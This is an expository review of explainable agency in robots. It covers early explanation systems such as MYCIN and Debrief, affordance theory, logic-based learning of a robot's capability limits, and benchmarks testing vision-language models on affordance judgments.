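# Explainable agency in robots: how a robot can say what it can and cannot do

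## What explainable agency is and why people want it

Explainable agency is the ability of an autonomous robot or software agent to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Suppose someone in an office asks a robot to fetch a book from the library. The robot replies that it can drive there and find the book but cannot bring it back, because the book is on the top shelf and the robot's arm reaches only the shelf below. It adds that it could carry the book if someone took it down first.

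A programmer could have scripted that reply, but it would be wrong once somebody moved the book. To work the reply out, the robot needs a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads to a goal: drive to the library, find the book, grasp it, carry it back. It also needs the preconditions of each action, the facts that must hold before the robot can act. Grasping requires the book to be within reach, and here it isn't. (Whether this arm can grasp this book is a question about what roboticists call an affordance, a possibility for action that depends jointly on an object, an agent and an action.) The robot has run into a capability limit, something it cannot do, or cannot do reliably, in a given situation. The same robot could fetch the same book from a lower shelf, so a list of skills in the manual would not show whether it can fetch the book.

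### What the term covers

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) introduced the term in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a two-page call for research. They argued that people would not trust autonomous agents until those agents could "explain their decisions and the reasoning that produced their choices". Their examples include a passenger who wonders why a self-driving car took an unfamiliar turn, and a commander who wants to know why a military robot dropped a high-priority goal for another. Their setting is narrower than the office exchange. The agent receives its instructions, works for a long stretch with little or no human contact, and then explains its actions in a debriefing. They thought this was far harder than explaining choices one at a time, as a recommender system does.

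Such an agent, in their analysis, needs four abilities:

- It can explain the decisions it made while planning: which alternatives it considered, what it expected of each, and why it preferred the one it chose.
- It can report what it did, in more or less detail as the occasion requires, and relate those actions to its goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request it can also propose what would have been better in hindsight, or what it would have done had things gone differently.
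- It can put all this in terms of the beliefs, goals and activities that people already use to talk about behaviour. (Meadows and Sridharan, two of the four authors, later developed a theory of explanations for human-robot collaboration.)

Three components are supposed to make this possible. The agent needs to represent its choices as well as states and actions, including the options it rejected and the criteria it applied. It needs an episodic memory of what it considered, what it did and what went wrong, along with the reasons. It also needs to be able to interpret a question, find the relevant part of the record and report it intelligibly. The memory is probably the most demanding component, because a robot that stores only its actions can report what it did but not what it decided against. Langley and colleagues compare this memory to the think-aloud protocols that psychologists collect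 from people solving problems. By their account, most of the technology existed in 2017, but they knew of no system that had all four abilities.

The definition leaves open whether a plausible explanation made up afterwards would count, but Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, ruled it out. An agent has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and only genuine insight into why it acted counts as a reason. Such an explanation is usually called faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the behaviour and does not merely sound plausible. Langley concluded that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice". A policy is a rule or trained network that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, and many recent robots run on opaque networks of this kind. The best-known kind, the vision-language-action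 model, turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements.

If Langley is right, these robots lack explainable agency no matter how fluently they talk. One response is to add logs and a planner whose decisions the robot can report, but then someone has to show that the report matches what the network did. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a language model with no access to a robot's logs and true capabilities might make up its answers.

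### From replayed rules to recalled decisions

Programs have explained their own conclusions since the 1970s. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infectious diseases, began with a command that displayed the rule it was currently trying. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's makers used the command for debugging and only later saw that it could help physicians if the rule appeared in English. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the commands that developed from it. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule behind the question, with the conditions already established and the one still missing. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served. The physician could also type HOW to see the grounds for a particular fact, which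 were sometimes just "You said so".

All this drew on a record of every goal MYCIN had pursued and every rule it had tried, including why any rule had failed. MYCIN could therefore also explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion, by showing what had blocked the rules leading to it. The office robot's answer about the shelf has the same form.

Swartout identified a limit of replay in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. Translating a program's code or execution trace into English shows the user what the program did but not why that was reasonable, because the programmer needs that knowledge only while writing the program and never puts it into the code. Programmers could write the justifications by hand, but Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, objected that nobody can guarantee that prewritten text still matches a program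 that keeps changing. They wanted explanations to come directly from the knowledge the program uses to solve problems, and they wanted the system to handle follow-up questions and adjust to what its user knew.

These systems gave advice, but an agent that acts over time must also remember what it did and why. In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) addressed this problem with Debrief, a program attached to a simulated fighter pilot. During a flight, Debrief records each decision and the changes in the pilot's situation. Afterwards, a user can point to a statement in the mission summary, such as that the pilot started using its weapons, and ask for the reason. Debrief then recalls the situation and reruns the pilot's decision procedure, disconnected from the flight simulator. If the procedure produces the same decision, Debrief repeats the run with facts removed from the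 situation one by one. The explanation includes only the facts whose removal changes the decision.

For the decision to use weapons, this took seven replays of altered situations. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five showed which facts about it mattered, such as that it was known to be hostile. The method also identifies alternative actions. Under slightly different circumstances, the pilot would have flown toward the other aircraft to close the distance.

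Debrief's answers are likely to be faithful because they come from rerunning the procedure that made the decision. Johnson notes that Debrief may miss the reason when the simulated pilot acted because some condition was absent. That would be a serious gap in a robot that has to explain its limits, because many limits are absences, such as having no key, no free hand or no map of the third floor. According to Johnson, who gives no figures, US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried the system found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. They also kept asking why the agent believed what it said it believed, so Johnson added a question type for that.

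Ten years later van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, added a simpler facility to a US Army training game. After a mission the trainee could click on a simulated soldier and ask about the platoon's task, its progress or its ammunition. The soldier could report that the platoon would secure a building's perimeter and then assault it. It could not explain why the perimeter had to come first, because the game had the same problem Swartout described: it stored the order of the steps without the reason for it. Langley and colleagues criticized both military systems for a different reason, which was that their agents followed stored knowledge and did not make their own plans.

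*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) found 303 papers and reviewed the 62 that met its criteria, 30 of which were from 2017 and 2018. Of the 62, 32% contained no evaluation, and the user studies mostly used fairly simple scenarios. In 39 papers, the explanations were not based on any theory from psychology or social science. Only 16% adapted the explanation to the person receiving it, although the field agreed that non-experts needed this. Almost all the work was about agents explaining themselves to people rather than to one another.

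The review also separates this field from the better-known effort to interpret machine learning, which tries to explain how data led a trained model to an output. Explainable agency is concerned with how goals and circumstances led an agent to an action. Routledge's *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, a collection edited by Silvia Tulli and David Aha, adds that interpretable machine learning typically serves experts, while explainable agency must also serve end users and is therefore best tested in studies with human subjects. Explainable agency remains the smaller field. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, writes that most research on explainable AI is about machine learning.

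### Why it acted, whether it can, and why it cannot

The historical work is mostly about the question of why the agent did what it did. A person dealing with the office robot has at least two more questions: whether it can fetch the book and, if not, why not. These questions need different information, so a robot may be able to answer one but not the others.

To explain an action, the robot has to recover a past decision. Winikoff's running example is an agent that went to the office kitchen for coffee. If asked why it picked up its own staff card on the way, the agent can cite reasons it already had when it acted: a goal (kitchen coffee), some beliefs (it had a card, and the colleague with the better coffee machine was out) and a preference (its own card over a colleague's).

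To say whether it can do a task, a robot must predict its own performance. This prediction is a form of self-assessment, the robot's estimate of how well it will do, is doing or has done. The estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated chances of success match actual success rates. A well-calibrated robot might predict from experience that it will drop one glass in five, yet be unable to explain why.

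The question of why a robot cannot do something differs from the others because there may be no episode to remember. If the robot refuses a request immediately, its episodic memory has no events to draw on. It has to answer from what it represents about its body, its surroundings and the action in question. The 2017 framework, with its debriefing after a long mission, does not fit this case very well. Langley acknowledged the case two years later, citing a robot by Briggs and Scheutz that gives reasons why it cannot carry out a task. Its five types of reason include lack of knowledge and lack of physical ability.

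Wachowiak and colleagues provide some evidence on which of these questions people ask. They showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions that these people would want to put to the robot. Questions about what the robot can do made up 12.6% of the total and why-questions 9.8%. Most of the ability questions were about some further skill ("Can you wash the dishes for me too?"). Only 17 questions were about where the robot's abilities end, and only 26 were about why it had failed or been unable to do something.

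The materials are only weak evidence that few people care about limits. The videos came from public demonstrations, which tend to show robots succeeding, and only a few of the written reports contained a failure. The importance ratings also suggest that people do care. Participants gave their highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle difficulties and make sure that it acted correctly, while why-questions came second from the bottom. People seem to want to know beforehand what could go wrong more than they want reasons afterwards.

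### Explanation and transparency

Transparency here means the availability of information about how a system works, whatever the source. Writers on the subject often use the word interchangeably with "explanation", but a robot's own explanations are only one source. Others are technical documentation, stored logs, published test results and inspection by outsiders. A robot that gives no explanations could still be highly transparent to anyone with access to these.

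A system can also record behaviour that its users cannot ask about. Early versions of the Army game let trainees question squads and fire teams as well as platoons. Van Lent and colleagues removed the explanations for these smaller units, partly to keep the trainee's attention on the platoons and partly because the explanations had exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The game still recorded what the smaller units did, but trainees could no longer ask about it. This is worrying even if nobody acted in bad faith, because whoever builds the explanation facility decides which questions it will accept, and a person who relies on it alone cannot tell what is missing.

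The distinction matters most for oversight, which is people's ability to monitor a system, correct or stop it, and hold someone responsible for it. Oversight depends on transparency, but how much of it should come from the robot's own account of itself is a separate question. Transparency that a good log would provide anyway is not an argument for explainable agency.

### Four claims about what explanations do

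The reasons for wanting explanations have changed less than the technology. MYCIN's makers listed understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They also reported a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for accepting a system. Among the papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed, transparency was the most common motive (28 of 62), closely followed by trust. Winikoff's reasons include appropriate trust and accountability.

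Trust is a poor summary of why people want explainable agency, because more trust is not always better. Someone who trusts a robot that drops things is worse off than someone who doesn't. The case for explainable agency is easier to judge as four separate claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false.

One claim is that explanations help people delegate the right tasks. Everyone who works with a robot forms a mental model, a set of beliefs about how it works and what it can do. Anjomshoae and colleagues point out that when a robot offers no explanation, people make one up, which may not match how the robot works. A person who learns that the arm stops short of the top shelf can work out, without asking again, that the box on top of the cabinet is also out of reach. The natural test is whether people who have heard a robot's explanations are better at predicting its success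 on new tasks, and assign work accordingly. Langley and colleagues also proposed prediction as a measure. It would count against the claim if these people only felt better informed, or if people who spent the same time watching the robot did just as well.

Preventing unsafe reliance depends on how people behave once the robot has been given a task. The aim is trust calibration, a match between how much a person relies on a robot and how reliable it is. An explanation might help by revealing a weakness, or by accompanying an abstention, in which the robot does not act on an unclear, mistaken or impossible instruction and instead says so or asks about it. Evidence that explanations help would show people relying on the robot less where it is unreliable and no less where it is reliable. If people rely on it more everywhere, including where it is wrong, the explanations are doing harm, even though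 higher scores on trust questionnaires would make them look successful. If people rely on it less everywhere, the explanations have also failed, because people are doing work that the robot could have done safely.

People may also want explanations so that they can correct the robot or teach it. This idea dates back at least to a 1973 essay by Gorry, which influenced the MYCIN team. Gorry argued that a program must identify the steps and facts in its deductions so that an expert can correct them. If explanations help in this way, people who get them should find faults faster and choose better remedies, and the robot should perform better afterwards. This claim is also the most vulnerable to unfaithful explanations. Suppose the office robot says it failed to fetch a book because its arm is too short, when the real problem is that its camera cannot read the spines. Someone moves the books down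 a shelf, and the robot still comes back with nothing. Evidence that explanations led people to fix the wrong thing would count heavily against the claim, even if people were satisfied with the explanations.

The remaining claim is that explanations make someone answerable when things go wrong. MYCIN's developers argued that physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for acting on advice and so have to understand the grounds for it. With robots, more parties can share responsibility, since the person who gave the order, the owner and the manufacturer may all have contributed to the harm. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would blame the software for failures that their own orders had caused. The claim would be supported if investigators who had the robot's account more often traced an accident to the right decision and to a person who could have prevented it. It would be undermined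 if logs alone served them equally well, or if a fluent account steered blame toward whoever it happened to mention. Accountability is not among the seven motives in the 2019 review, so this claim had attracted little direct study by then. What accountability rules require of a robot's records is a separate, legal question.

The same explanation can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. If a robot says "I can't reach it," a colleague in a hurry knows enough to ask somebody else. An engineer would want the measured distance and an investigator would want the time-stamped record, but the colleague would find either one a nuisance.

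### Justified agency

The robot's reasons so far have been about goals and physical facts, but people's reasons often include rules as well. Langley (2019) describes a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, speeding, running red lights and at one point driving along the pavement. When asked about it later, the driver says that a life was in danger and that this outweighed traffic law and good manners. Nearly all of the explanation concerns social norms and which ones take priority.

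Langley says that an agent has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, and justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. Following norms gives the office robot another kind of reason to refuse a request. The book might be within easy reach on a colleague's desk, and the robot might leave it there because people do not take things from other people's desks. Reporting this as "I can't" would mislead the listener about what the robot's arm can reach and hide the fact that the robot needs only the colleague's permission.

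Langley hypothesizes that any system with both explainable and normative agency will also have justified agency, with no further machinery. He insists that this is not true by definition. He reasons that an agent can store norms in much the same way as goals, so whatever lets it explain a choice by citing a goal will also let it cite a norm. To test this, he proposes building two extensions to one agent architecture, one for explanation and one for norms, and checking that each works on its own. The researcher then merges them and sees whether the resulting system gives acceptable explanations in terms of norms. A simulated city with traffic laws and pedestrians would be a suitable setting. If the merged system fails, norms probably differ from goals in some important way, perhaps because weighing one norm against another requires reasoning that ordinary planning does not use.

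Langley envisions a distant future in which self-driving cars defend themselves in civil suits and military robots win courts martial. This fits poorly with the claim about answerability, which was about finding a responsible person. A car that argues its own case well may help a court understand what happened, but it cannot pay damages, and the better its defence, the easier it is for its owner and maker to avoid responsibility.

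## How a robot represents what it can and cannot do

The office robot can report that its arm cannot reach the top shelf only if it has some record of its arm, the shelf and what reaching requires. Roboticists often base this record on affordances, a concept from the psychology of perception.

### A limit that depends on two things

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordance" in the 1970s for what an environment offers an animal. For example, an adult can sit on a knee-high ledge, but the same ledge blocks a crawling baby.

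Warren (1984) made the idea measurable in *Perceiving affordances*. In three experiments on stair climbing, he varied the height of the riser, the vertical part of a step, relative to leg length. A biomechanical model predicted the height at which people would stop judging a stair climbable, and measurements of energy use predicted which riser height they would prefer by eye. *Climbability*, a University of Oklahoma teaching page, puts Warren's boundary at 88% of leg length, where leg length is standing height minus sitting height. The limit is therefore about 70 cm for someone with 80 cm legs and about 84 cm for someone with 95 cm legs. A 75 cm step is climbable only for the second person, so predicting whether a step is climbable requires measuring both the step and the person.

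Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define the "critical point", where an action shifts from possible to impossible, in very different ways, which muddles comparisons between studies. A robot's designer must also choose how to define this boundary. The highest shelf an arm has ever reached is probably higher than the highest shelf it reaches nine times in ten, and a robot that reports the first height will disappoint people who expected the second.

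### In the world or in the agent

Gibson thought of affordances as part of the environment, a view others have disputed ever since. Sarathy and Scheutz (2018) review the main positions in *A Logic-Based Computational Framework for Inferring Cognitive Affordances*. Turvey kept affordances in the environment but treated them as dispositions that an agent's actions bring out, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. Stoffregen assigned them to the agent and the environment as a single system. Norman distinguished real affordances in the world from perceived affordances in the mind. Vera and Simon moved furthest from Gibson by treating affordances as symbol structures inside the agent that guide its decisions.

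In *Representation, Use, and Acquisition of Affordances in Cognitive Systems* (2018), Langley, Sridharan and Meadows distinguish affordances in the environment from an agent's internal representation of them, and say that their theory is about the representation. This seems the right choice for explanation, because a robot can report only what it represents. Whether the report is true still depends on the environment. A robot may represent a door as one it can open when it can't, or as one it can't open when it can, and these two errors have very different consequences for the people around it.

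In Langley and colleagues' theory, an affordance is a concept that specifies the situations and kinds of agent for which an activity has a particular effect. It relates three things: how the agent uses an object, how the object is built, and what the agent is like. For example, a sledgehammer affords hammering only to someone strong enough to swing it. Langley and colleagues observe that work in AI and robotics has rarely included the agent's own features, which is surprising if Warren is right about stairs.

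They also claim that many affordances are matters of degree. The back of a hatchet and the flat heel of a shoe can both drive a nail, but the hatchet does it better. Their other claim is that complex affordances break down into simpler ones. To hammer with a tool, an agent must be able to grasp the handle, lift the tool and bring its flat head down on the nail. This second claim matters more for explanation, because a robot that represents the simpler affordances separately can report that the handle is too slippery, and someone can then wipe it. They offered these proposals without an implementation or an experiment, but Sridharan and Meadows had already built a system around the three-way relation.

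### Writing a limit as a rule

Sridharan, Meadows and Gomez (2017), in *What Can I Not Do?*, wanted a robot to discover its own limits and take them into account when planning. They tested their architecture in two simulated domains. In the blocks domain, a robot arm stacks blocks, and the robot doesn't know that a magnetic arm cannot move a wooden block or that a small arm cannot move a large one. In the office domain, a robot carries objects between an office, a kitchen, a library and a workshop. Its arm may be weak or strong, padded or unpadded, and short, medium or long. There the robot lacks four facts:

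- To lift something heavy, the arm must be strong.
- To lift something fragile, it must be padded.
- Heavy doors also need a strong arm.
- If the knob is high, the arm must be medium or long.

The robot starts with some knowledge. *Causal laws* give the effects of actions, such as that picking up an object puts it in the robot's hand. *Executability conditions* state when an action is impossible. For example, the robot cannot pick up an object that is in another room. *State constraints* are facts that hold regardless of action, such as that nothing is in two places at once. The robot also has *defaults* with exceptions, for example that books are usually in the library but cookbooks are in the kitchen.

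The architecture translates these statements into Answer Set Prolog, a logic programming language. A solver then computes sets of beliefs that fit the statements, and the robot plans by finding a set in which its actions lead to the goal. The language lets the robot withdraw a conclusion when new information contradicts it, which is essential because the robot starts by assuming it can do things that it can't.

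A forbidding affordance is a combination of object, agent and action attributes that rules the action out. Two general rules encode it, given here in slightly more readable notation:

```
forbidden(ID, A)       if  forbidding_affordance(ID, A)  and  not fails(ID, A)
A does not occur       if  forbidden(ID, A)
```

The second rule removes the action A from every plan. The first makes a prohibition apply unless it "fails". The word is easy to misread, since it is the prohibition that fails and not the action. The robot then needs the conditions for each particular limit. For the weak arm and the heavy object they are:

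```
forbidding_affordance(id1, pickup(R, O))
fails(id1, pickup(R, O))   if  not weight(O, heavy)
fails(id1, pickup(R, O))   if  not armstrength(R, weak)
```

The prohibition applies only when the object is heavy and the arm is weak, as intended.

The roundabout form has the side effect of treating ignorance as permission. In Answer Set Prolog, "not" in front of a statement means that the robot does not believe it, which is weaker than believing it to be false. A robot that does not know what a box weighs does not believe that the box is heavy, so the prohibition does not apply and the robot can plan to lift the box. That may be reasonable for a robot that learns from its mistakes, but one that people rely on to warn them should have the opposite default.

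Executability conditions and forbidding affordances both remove actions from plans. Sridharan and Meadows (2017), in *An Architecture for Discovering Affordances, Causal Laws, and Executability Conditions*, distinguish them by what they can refer to. A forbidding affordance must refer to attributes of the objects in the action, or of the agent and an object, whereas an executability condition has no such restriction and can refer to something like the robot's current location. This difference would matter to a listener because a robot in the wrong room can drive to the right one, but a robot with a weak arm needs help.

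### The short arm and the high knob

A worked example in *What Can I Not Do?* shows how the robot learns such a rule. The robot, whose arm is strong but short, is in the kitchen and has to get a book that it expects to find in the library. The library has two light doors, one with a high knob and the other with a knob at medium height. The robot doesn't know that knob height matters, so it plans to open the door with the high knob, move into the library and pick up the book. Its attempt to open the door fails.

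When the robot fails to open a door and nothing in its knowledge predicted the failure, the surprise triggers learning. The robot uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and finds out which ones lead to reward. The reward is normally for success, but here the robot makes the unexpected failure its goal and looks for combinations of situation and action that reproduce it.

For each situation *s* and action *a*, the robot keeps a number Q(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the total reward that will follow. In the standard form of the method, which Sridharan and colleagues adapt, each attempt adjusts the estimate like this:

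Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how far one attempt moves the estimate. In the experiments α was 0.1, and the reward was 10 or 0. A round of attempts ends when time runs out or the door opens, and everything then returns to its starting position. During learning, the program varies the attributes of the robot and the doors, so the robot gains experience with different arms and knobs.

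The program sorts these experiences into a binary decision tree. Each branching point tests one attribute, such as whether the knob is high. A path from the top of the tree to a leaf describes part of a situation together with an action, and the leaf stores the estimated value. The tree groups similar situations, so the robot doesn't have to learn about every door separately.

Next, the program builds candidate rules from combinations of the attributes in the high-value paths. It then draws random samples from the tree and adds each sample's value to the tally of every candidate it matches. In an example from the blocks domain, the candidate "magnetic arm, non-metallic block" starts with a value of 9 from a case with a red block. A case with a blue block also matches, because the candidate does not include colour, and it adds 10, for a mean of 9.5 over two samples.

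The program discards candidates that gained no further support and those that only add conditions to a better-supported candidate. It then runs up to ten validation tests on the rest. Each test starts from a situation in which the action works, changes as little as possible to make the candidate apply, and tries the action again. If the action still works, the candidate is wrong. The tests never reject a correct candidate, but an incorrect one can pass.

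The robot ends up with this rule:

```
forbidding_affordance(id1, opendoor(R, D))
fails(id1, opendoor(R, D))   if  not armlength(R, short)
fails(id1, opendoor(R, D))   if  not knobpos(D, high)
```

(The last line of the published listing has "pickup" in place of "opendoor", which, taken literally, would stop a short-armed robot from opening any door.) The robot plans again. It opens the second door, moves into the library and picks up the book.

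With this rule, a robot could say, "I can't open that door, because my arm is short and its knob is high." The explanation would be faithful because it comes from the same rule that removed the action from the plan. The two "fails" lines also show that a longer arm or a lower knob would remove the limit. Sridharan and Meadows think such rules suit spoken explanation because each relates a partial description of a situation to an action. One of their sample sentences is about a small robot that may be able to lift a large cylinder if the cylinder isn't heavy. However, they report only proof-of-concept trials of this advantage, and the system in the door example produced a rule and a plan but no speech.

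The rule contains less information than the sentence might suggest, because "short" and "high" are labels a programmer assigned, with no measurements behind them. Warren's boundary is a ratio, so it also applies to legs and steps that nobody has tested. The robot's rule doesn't cover a medium arm, and an engineer couldn't use it to work out how many centimetres too short an arm is.

A bigger worry is that the method depends on varying the robot's own body. This is easy in simulation, but a physical robot has one arm and tries every door with it. It could learn that it can't open doors with high knobs, yet its own experience would give it no evidence that the length of its arm is the reason. For that, it would need reports from other robots or a simulator that already represents the effects of arm length. In the follow-up experiments, Sridharan and Meadows used the withheld rules to simulate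 the outcomes of actions, so the robot was recovering facts that someone had already written down. This is a fair test of the learning method, but it doesn't test whether a robot could discover its limits in a real building.

### How many limits the robot found

Sridharan and colleagues scored the learned rules on *recall*, the share of the real limits that the robot discovered, and *precision*, the share of its discovered rules that exactly match a real limit. In 1,000 trials in the blocks domain, the robot explored 10% of the possible combinations of attributes and found 1,570 of 2,000 limits, a recall of 0.79. Only three of its rules were wrong. In the office domain, with the same share explored, it found only 533 of 2,000 limits, a recall of 0.27, again with precision near 1.

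More exploration helped. The figures for the office domain, including two runs with noise, were:

| Share explored | Noise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 10% | none | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| 20% | none | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.21 | 0.79 |

Noise is the chance that one random fact is added to or removed from an action's outcome. The slight rise in recall at 3% noise is not statistically significant, but the fall in precision is large. Nearly all the wrong rules were too specific rather than false. For example, one forbade opening a door with a high knob when the arm was short *and padded*.

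That rule is adequate for planning because it never blocks an action that would have worked, but it is a bad explanation. Someone told that the robot can't open the door because its arm is short and padded may take off the padding. The rule would then no longer apply, and the robot would try the door again.

Because the robot's precision is high and its recall is low, a limit it reports is almost certainly real, but when it reports none, it may not have found the limit yet. At a recall of 0.27, a robot with the four office limits would have found about one of them on average, and it would accept the other kinds of impossible task without comment. It would be more accurate for the robot to say "I know of nothing that stops me" than "I can do that", though most listeners probably would not notice the difference.

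The robot also has to fail before it learns anything, because only an unexpected outcome triggers learning. A failed attempt at a door wastes a few seconds, but a first failure with a full tray of glasses could break them.

The rules were useful for planning because they reduced the number of plans the robot considered. For randomly chosen goals in the office domain, the planner found 3.90 plans on average without the rules and 1.87 with them. In the blocks domain, the averages were 2.84 and 1.67. All the plans found with the rules were correct.

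In a follow-up study, Sridharan and Meadows had the robot work out which parts of its knowledge could be relevant to a failure and search only those. This cut 55,296 combinations of fixed attributes to between 8 and 128. Average recall across affordances, causal laws and executability conditions rose to 0.98, though this is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.27 because the robot in these experiments mostly looked for one missing rule at a time. Precision was 0.72, rising to 0.91 with ten validation tests per rule.

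Sridharan and Meadows (2018), in *Knowledge Representation and Interactive Learning of Domain Knowledge for Human-Robot Interaction*, added exceptions, which they call positive affordances. For example, the robot cannot label an object with a brittle surface unless the object is heavy and the robot's arm is electromagnetic. This version could also learn that an action exists, and what it does, from a person's description of another robot at work. Recall was 0.92 for the limits and effects of labelling and 0.88 for those of serving, with precision of about 0.95 after validation. Noise remained a serious problem, and when 10% of outcomes were noisy, recall fell to 0.69 and validated precision to 0.53. Nearly half of the robot's rules were then wrong, mostly because they were too specific. Sridharan and Meadows still evaluated the robot in simulation, but they used statistics from physical robots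 to make the outcomes realistic.

### Context, manners and uncertainty

All these rules are about physical attributes, yet people often leave an object alone for other reasons. A hammer in a museum display would drive a nail as well as one in a toolbox. Sarathy and Scheutz want robots to represent this too, and use the term "cognitive affordance" for an action possibility that depends on social, aesthetic and ethical considerations as well as physical ones. (Scheutz also worked on the robot mentioned earlier that gives reasons for refusing instructions.)

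Their rules have the form *f* ∧ *c* ⇒ *a*, with an interval [α, β] attached. If the robot perceives the feature *f* in the context *c*, then the affordance *a* holds to a degree between α and β. The lower bound α is the support for the conclusion, and the distance from β to 1 is the support against it. An interval of [1, 1] means certainty and [0, 1] means complete ignorance. The robot can therefore distinguish having no evidence about a box from having mixed evidence, whereas under the 2017 rules it treats a box of unknown weight just like a light one. The interval expresses how sure the robot is that an action is available, not how likely the action is to succeed.

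In the main example, a person called Julia asks a kitchen robot for something clean to cut a tomato with. The robot sees a knife, with support of 0.95 that the knife has a sharp edge, and is certain (1.0) that it is in a kitchen. The rule that sharp-edged things in kitchens can be used for cutting has a lower bound of 0.8, so the support for cutting is 0.95 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the interval is [0.76, 1].

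Other rules concern where to hold the knife. People hold a knife by the handle to use it, but should hold it by the blade when handing it to someone. Because Julia asked the robot to bring the object, the blade scores slightly higher, at [0.98, 0.99] against [0.96, 0.99] for the handle. Once the robot has picked up the knife, it detects that the knife is dirtier than it first appeared, and support for washing it rises sharply. Support for giving it to Julia is equally high, although she asked for something clean. The framework only lists possible actions, so the robot's planner has to choose between them.

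A second experiment varied the social setting. The robot had to judge whether it could hand an object to someone who was reaching out and asking for it but looking the other way. It concluded that it could hand a wrench to a mechanic, but was much less ready to conclude that it could hand a glass of water to a patient in a care home. In a line of people passing buckets to a fire, the robot could always pass the bucket on, while someone handing out flyers had to wait until the other person was fully engaged.

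Sarathy and Scheutz say that the results match intuition, but this is weak support because they wrote the rules and chose the intervals themselves for each setting. The experiments show that the format can express these distinctions and that the arithmetic preserves them. Sarathy and Scheutz defer the question of how a robot would acquire the rules, so the 2017 architecture is well ahead on learning.

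It is also better suited to representing what a robot can't do. The examples in Sarathy and Scheutz's framework contain no explicit negative affordances. A robot that finds little support for using a knife has an interval such as [0, 0.95], which reflects a lack of evidence that it can and gives no reason why it can't. When several rules support the same conclusion, the program also merges them into one interval. In the kitchen, whether the robot can grasp a knife depends partly on where its gripper fits and partly on whether someone else is using the knife, so a low merged figure could reflect a physical obstacle or a social one. To tell Julia which it was, the robot would have to go back to the separate rules.

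### Affordances in vision-language models

In both approaches, someone has to supply the symbols, such as "heavy", "short" and "dirty", and connect them to what the robot senses. Vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of images and text, might make much of that work unnecessary. Such a model can answer questions about what a robot could do with the objects in a camera image. SayCan, an earlier robot system, instead restricts a language model's plans with separately learned affordances. Several recent studies test how good the vision-language models' answers are.

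*PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tests models on the properties of objects, their affordances, and physical constraints that would prevent an action. In one constraint question, the correct answer is that the robot can't keep food on a plate because the plate is upside down. Models did poorly on affordances. On average, the best one named at least one correct affordance for 40.9% of objects, and almost no model ever produced the full list.

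The second result is less bad than it sounds, because the scoring was strict. For each class of object, one annotator listed up to three of the most common affordances. For a chair, these were sitting, climbing and putting things on it. A model got no credit if it missed one of these, even if it offered other sensible uses. The questions also did not specify a robot, so they tested only what an object is generally good for, which is half of an affordance by Warren's standard.

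The low scores on constraints are harder to excuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Gundawar and colleagues single out as the strongest model in simulated scenes, averaged 25.8% there. (At least one of the printed averages is wrong. Another model, Qwen 3, has individual scores that average about 31% in the same scenes, but its overall average is printed as 3.3%.) On questions about reach, the office robot's problem, no model scored above 30% from any camera angle. Results also changed with the viewpoint. When an object was hard to access because it was supporting another, Gemini was right in 90% of scenes from the front and 30% from the robot's own position. Each of these scores is based on only about ten scenes, and none of the models is newer than the first half of 2025.

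In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) described six small cylindrical robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and had the models identify which objects in a picture each robot could act on. One robot, for example, could scoop up objects under 1 kg and no wider than 30 cm. Checked against human labels for 100 different objects, the models consistently underestimated what the robots could do. They seldom credited a robot with an action it couldn't perform, but they often missed actions it could perform, especially unusual ones such as using an object as a tool in a new way.

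This error is the opposite of the one in the 2017 architecture. A robot that relied on these models would turn down work it could do, and people who trusted its answers would do that work themselves. Jones and colleagues value the low rate of false claims for safety but warn that such robots would underuse their abilities. Some of the false denials may come from the test format, in which a model lists the objects that suit each action and every omission counts as a "no". When given a description of a humanoid robot, for instance, the models often listed other human-like actions but left out pushing, which lowered their scores. If asked directly whether the robot could push the box, a model might well have answered yes.

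A model can also give the right answer without using the picture. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) showed three OpenAI models images of 19 objects with movable parts, such as doors and buttons, and asked which action the relevant part allows. Always giving the most common action would have been right 53% of the time. When the prompt marked the part's location but did not name it, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each scored 26% and GPT-5 scored 53%, so none beat that baseline. When the prompt named the part but did not locate it, GPT-4o mini scored 74% and the other two each scored 68%.

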